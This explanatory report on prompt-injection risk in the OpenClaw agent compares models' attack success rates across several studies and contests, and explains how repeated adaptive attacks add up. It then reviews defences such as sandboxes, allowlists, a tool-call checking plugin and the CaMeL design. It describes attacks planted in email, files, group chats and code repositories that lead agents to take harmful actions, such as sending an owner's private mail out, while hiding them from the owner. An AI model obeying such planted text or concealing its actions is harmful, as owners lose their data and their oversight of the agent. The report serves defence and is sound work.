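Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people should not run OpenClaw on cheap models, naming Haiku (Anthropic's small Claude model) and local models, which run on the owner's machine. He liked the idea of a fully local OpenClaw but called weak local models "very gullible". Fridman suggested that smarter models would be harder to attack but could do more damage once compromised, and Steinberger agreed.

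OpenClaw's maintainers now give similar advice in the documentation. They recommend the newest, best-tier model for any agent that can run tools or reach files. They advise owners who must use a smaller model to sandbox every session, keep tools read-only and normally switch off web access. They say a small model is usually fine for a chat assistant with no tools and only trusted input. They call model choice the "first and cheapest layer" of defence, a change of emphasis from January, when they told owners to trust the model last.

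The warning about weak local models is well supported. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), three small models that anyone can download followed between 84% and 90% of injected instructions, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. However, the test had models write compliance documents rather than act as agents, and the three small models were at least two years old.

Some newer downloadable models do far better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) tested 11 of them on simulated office tasks, with one fixed attack planted in material the agent read. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never carried out the attacker's goal in 949 attempts each, while Inkling 1T did so 43.4% of the time. DeepSeek's previous Flash model had failed 17.9% of the time. Whether a model is local is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to prompt injection, though many of these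 models are too large for an ordinary home computer.

### The 272,000-attack arena

The maintainers' main evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. The planted text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave it out of its final reply.

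Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%. Among the Claude models, the rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from an opening round.

The concealment rule makes the models look safer than they would be for an OpenClaw owner. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but only about a quarter of those attempts also passed the concealment check on the reply. If an agent forwards its owner's private mail overnight, the mail has leaked even if the agent mentions it in the morning.

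Attackers in the competition also had more help than usual, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

The Haiku result doesn't fit well with Steinberger's warning, since Haiku 4.5 was much harder to manipulate than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haiku also did fairly well in *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, where attacks compromised it in 8.4% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models tested. But those attacks disrupted Haiku's work even when they failed to take it over, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

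Dziemian and colleagues also ran Haiku with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and Opus with it switched off, which may have helped Haiku's results. Even so, Haiku failed more than twice as often as Opus, so Steinberger's advice makes sense for someone choosing between Claude models. It is less useful for comparing models from different companies, because the researchers found only a weak, statistically non-significant link between capability and resistance. A model's injection results are a better guide for owners than its price or general ability.

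### Tests on OpenClaw itself

Irarrázaval's email contest, hackmyclaw, is the most encouraging of the OpenClaw tests, since more than 6,000 emails were sent to Claude Opus 4.6 and all of them failed. But the conditions favoured the agent. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, because answering everyone would have cost too much. It could still send replies, but attackers had to overcome that instruction as well as the rule protecting the file, and they learned almost nothing from a failed email.

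Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection afterward, but would still not give an agent arbitrary permissions. Willison (2026) agreed that the labs' training appeared to make attacks much harder. He added that 6,000 failed attacks offer "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

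Zhao and colleagues ran the same 169 attacks against OpenClaw with each of five models, which shows how much the choice of model matters. The attacks arrived through group chats, email, local documents, code repositories and an online tutorial. Every group-chat attack succeeded with every model, so excluding those attacks makes the models easier to compare.

| Model | Success rate, all 169 attacks | Success rate, 154 attacks outside group chats |
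|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 22.7% |

Outside group chats, changing the model cut the attack success rate by a factor of up to 12. That supports Steinberger's general point, but GPT-5.3-Codex was among the strongest models of early 2026 and still did badly. Two of the four attacks that used malicious code repositories succeeded even against Opus 4.6.

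*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 205 test cases covering 13 stages of an attack, from reconnaissance (gathering information that could help an attacker later) to data theft. OpenClaw completed none of the data-theft cases with GPT-5.4-Mini and 20% with Kimi K2.5. The small model again did better than Steinberger's rule would suggest, but it still completed 71.4% of the reconnaissance cases. Each stage had only about 16 cases on average, so a few results could change these percentages noticeably.

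The researchers also tested the same model, Kimi K2.5, in different agents. Attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw, a hosted service built on OpenClaw. A model's score in one agent may therefore be weak evidence of how safe it is in another.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

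Under the same assumption, if hackmyclaw's true success rate were 0.05% per email, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 6,000 emails. The contest therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At that rate, 200 emails would still have almost a 10% chance of producing a leak.

Adaptive attacks violate the assumption of independence because the attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. The attacker can also reuse an attack that works. The email that veganmosfet developed against Claude Opus 4.8 worked in 8 of 10 runs, so its success rate against the next victim would be nearer 80% than 0.05%. The hackmyclaw bound applies only to the kinds of email that contestants sent.

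Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the risk. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the 4.7% rate would have risen to about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. A likely reason for the difference is that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so many of the extra attempts are made in situations where the model keeps resisting.

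A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, the model used in hackmyclaw. When the model was writing code, attackers failed in all 200 attempts. When it was operating a graphical interface, they had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. An OpenClaw agent may do both kinds of work, so its owner cannot rely on the coding result.

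The newest downloadable models show the same gap between fixed and persistent attacks. The fixed attack succeeded only 3.1% of the time against Beam, Abdulhamid and colleagues' model. The security company Gray Swan then used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Some of these tests ran in OpenClaw. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

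### What the sandbox protects

OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's shell commands and file tools in an isolated environment, such as a container. The Gateway runs outside the sandbox. If a prompt injection on a web page causes the agent to run an attacker's script, the script can reach only the files and networks that the owner has made available to the sandbox. This could limit the damage to one folder instead of the whole computer.

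Sandboxing does much less to protect a connected mail account. A sandboxed agent, like one on a separate Mac Mini, can still use its mail tool to follow instructions in a hostile message. The same applies to chat accounts, payment services and any password or key the agent can use. Walsh's memory attack would probably have worked in a sandbox too, because it needed only the agent's mail access and notes.

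The maintainers advise owners to keep secrets out of the files an agent can reach. OpenClaw starts a separate conversation for each incoming Gmail message, but according to the documentation, this does not restrict the agent's tools or file access.

The sandbox also remains optional, and The Register reported in August 2026 that version 2.0 still left it off by default. By contrast, NanoClaw, a much smaller alternative, runs everything in containers by default, and Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's praise for it. Sandboxes can also have flaws. One in OpenClaw, since fixed, let a compromised model change the sandbox policy.

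Willison recommends sandboxes for coding agents, which often need only one project's files, and he took a similar approach to OpenClaw. In *Running OpenClaw in Docker*, he wrote he was "not brave enough" to run it directly on his Mac, so he put the whole program, including the Gateway, in a container. The agent ran without administrator rights and could reach two folders on the Mac. He talked to it through a new Telegram bot.

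OpenClaw users have reached similar conclusions. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 543 security suggestions from Reddit comments and sorted them into seven groups, including isolation, tighter permissions, network restrictions and human approval. These suggestions come from experienced users, but the researchers did not test how well each one works.

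### Allowlists and restricted tools

An allowlist can limit who may message the agent, which commands it may run or where it may send data. Software enforces these limits, so they still apply after an injection has fooled the model. But owners have to know what each entry permits. Allowing Python, for example, lets the agent do almost anything a Python program can do. A stricter OpenClaw setting requires approval for code written directly into such a command.

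An empty allowlist can also mislead owners, because OpenClaw treats it as no restriction in the settings for fetching files and images from web addresses. Messaging between agents is on by default, and an empty list there lets every agent contact every other. An owner who creates a reader agent to isolate hostile mail must restrict messaging too, or the reader may be able to pass instructions to an agent with more power.

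Zhao and colleagues built a stronger version of these controls as an OpenClaw plugin. One part looked for signs of injection before the model read the text. The other checked each proposed tool call and allowed it, blocked it or asked a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the plugin interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. However, the researchers had written seven of its rules for the resources in their test, and they did not try attacks adapted to the plugin. The result shows that well-chosen rules can stop known attacks with few interruptions, but it does not show whether the same rules would stop new attacks.

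### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that prevents untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. Willison considered it the most promising design. If a user asks an agent to find a restaurant's address in Anna's email and send it to Ben, instructions hidden in the email can't make the agent take other actions.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program: find Anna's email, extract the address, send it to Ben. It does not see the email.
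2. A separate program, called an interpreter, carries out these steps. When it needs to extract the address, it gives the email to a second model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter records where the address came from and who may see it. It keeps those records attached to anything derived from the address.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the records against fixed security rules. It can then send the message, refuse or ask the user.

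If Anna's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may be misled by it but has no tool for forwarding email. The planning model never reads the instruction, so it cannot add it to the program. The attacker could still supply a false address, and Ben might go to the wrong restaurant.

This protection makes the agent less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss could be larger for OpenClaw, because people often want it to read a message and decide what to do next. A request such as "deal with whatever came in overnight" gives the planning model very little to plan from. Someone also has to write the security rules, and if the rules require approval too often, users may start approving everything.

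The researchers released code for their experiments, not a ready-made assistant. OpenClaw's reader agent resembles CaMeL's second model, but it passes free text to the main agent, which decides what to do. The plugin by Zhao and colleagues checks actions before they happen, as CaMeL does, but the model that plans them has already read the untrusted text. Dziemian and colleagues also called for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions, because some of their attacks worked across many models and scenarios with only small changes.

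### Which part of the trifecta each measure removes

Most of these measures remove only some of the private data, untrusted content or ways to send data out.

| Measure | Part of the trifecta it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | None, but the agent obeys fewer injected instructions | An adaptive attack may still work |
| Sandbox | Private data elsewhere on the computer, and outgoing connections from commands if the owner blocks them | Connected accounts and anything placed in the sandbox |
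| Sender allowlist | Untrusted content that strangers send directly | Forwarded messages, web pages and documents |
| Web tools switched off | Untrusted web pages, and requests that could carry data out | Email, chat and shell commands |
| Destination allowlist | Ways to send data to unapproved places | Leaks through approved recipients or services, and damage within the owner's accounts |
| Human approval before sending | Unattended ways to send data out | Mistaken or careless approvals |
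| Reader agent without tools | Direct contact between untrusted content and the main agent | Instructions carried in the summary |
| CaMeL | None, but untrusted content can no longer choose the agent's actions | False information, and gaps in the security rules |
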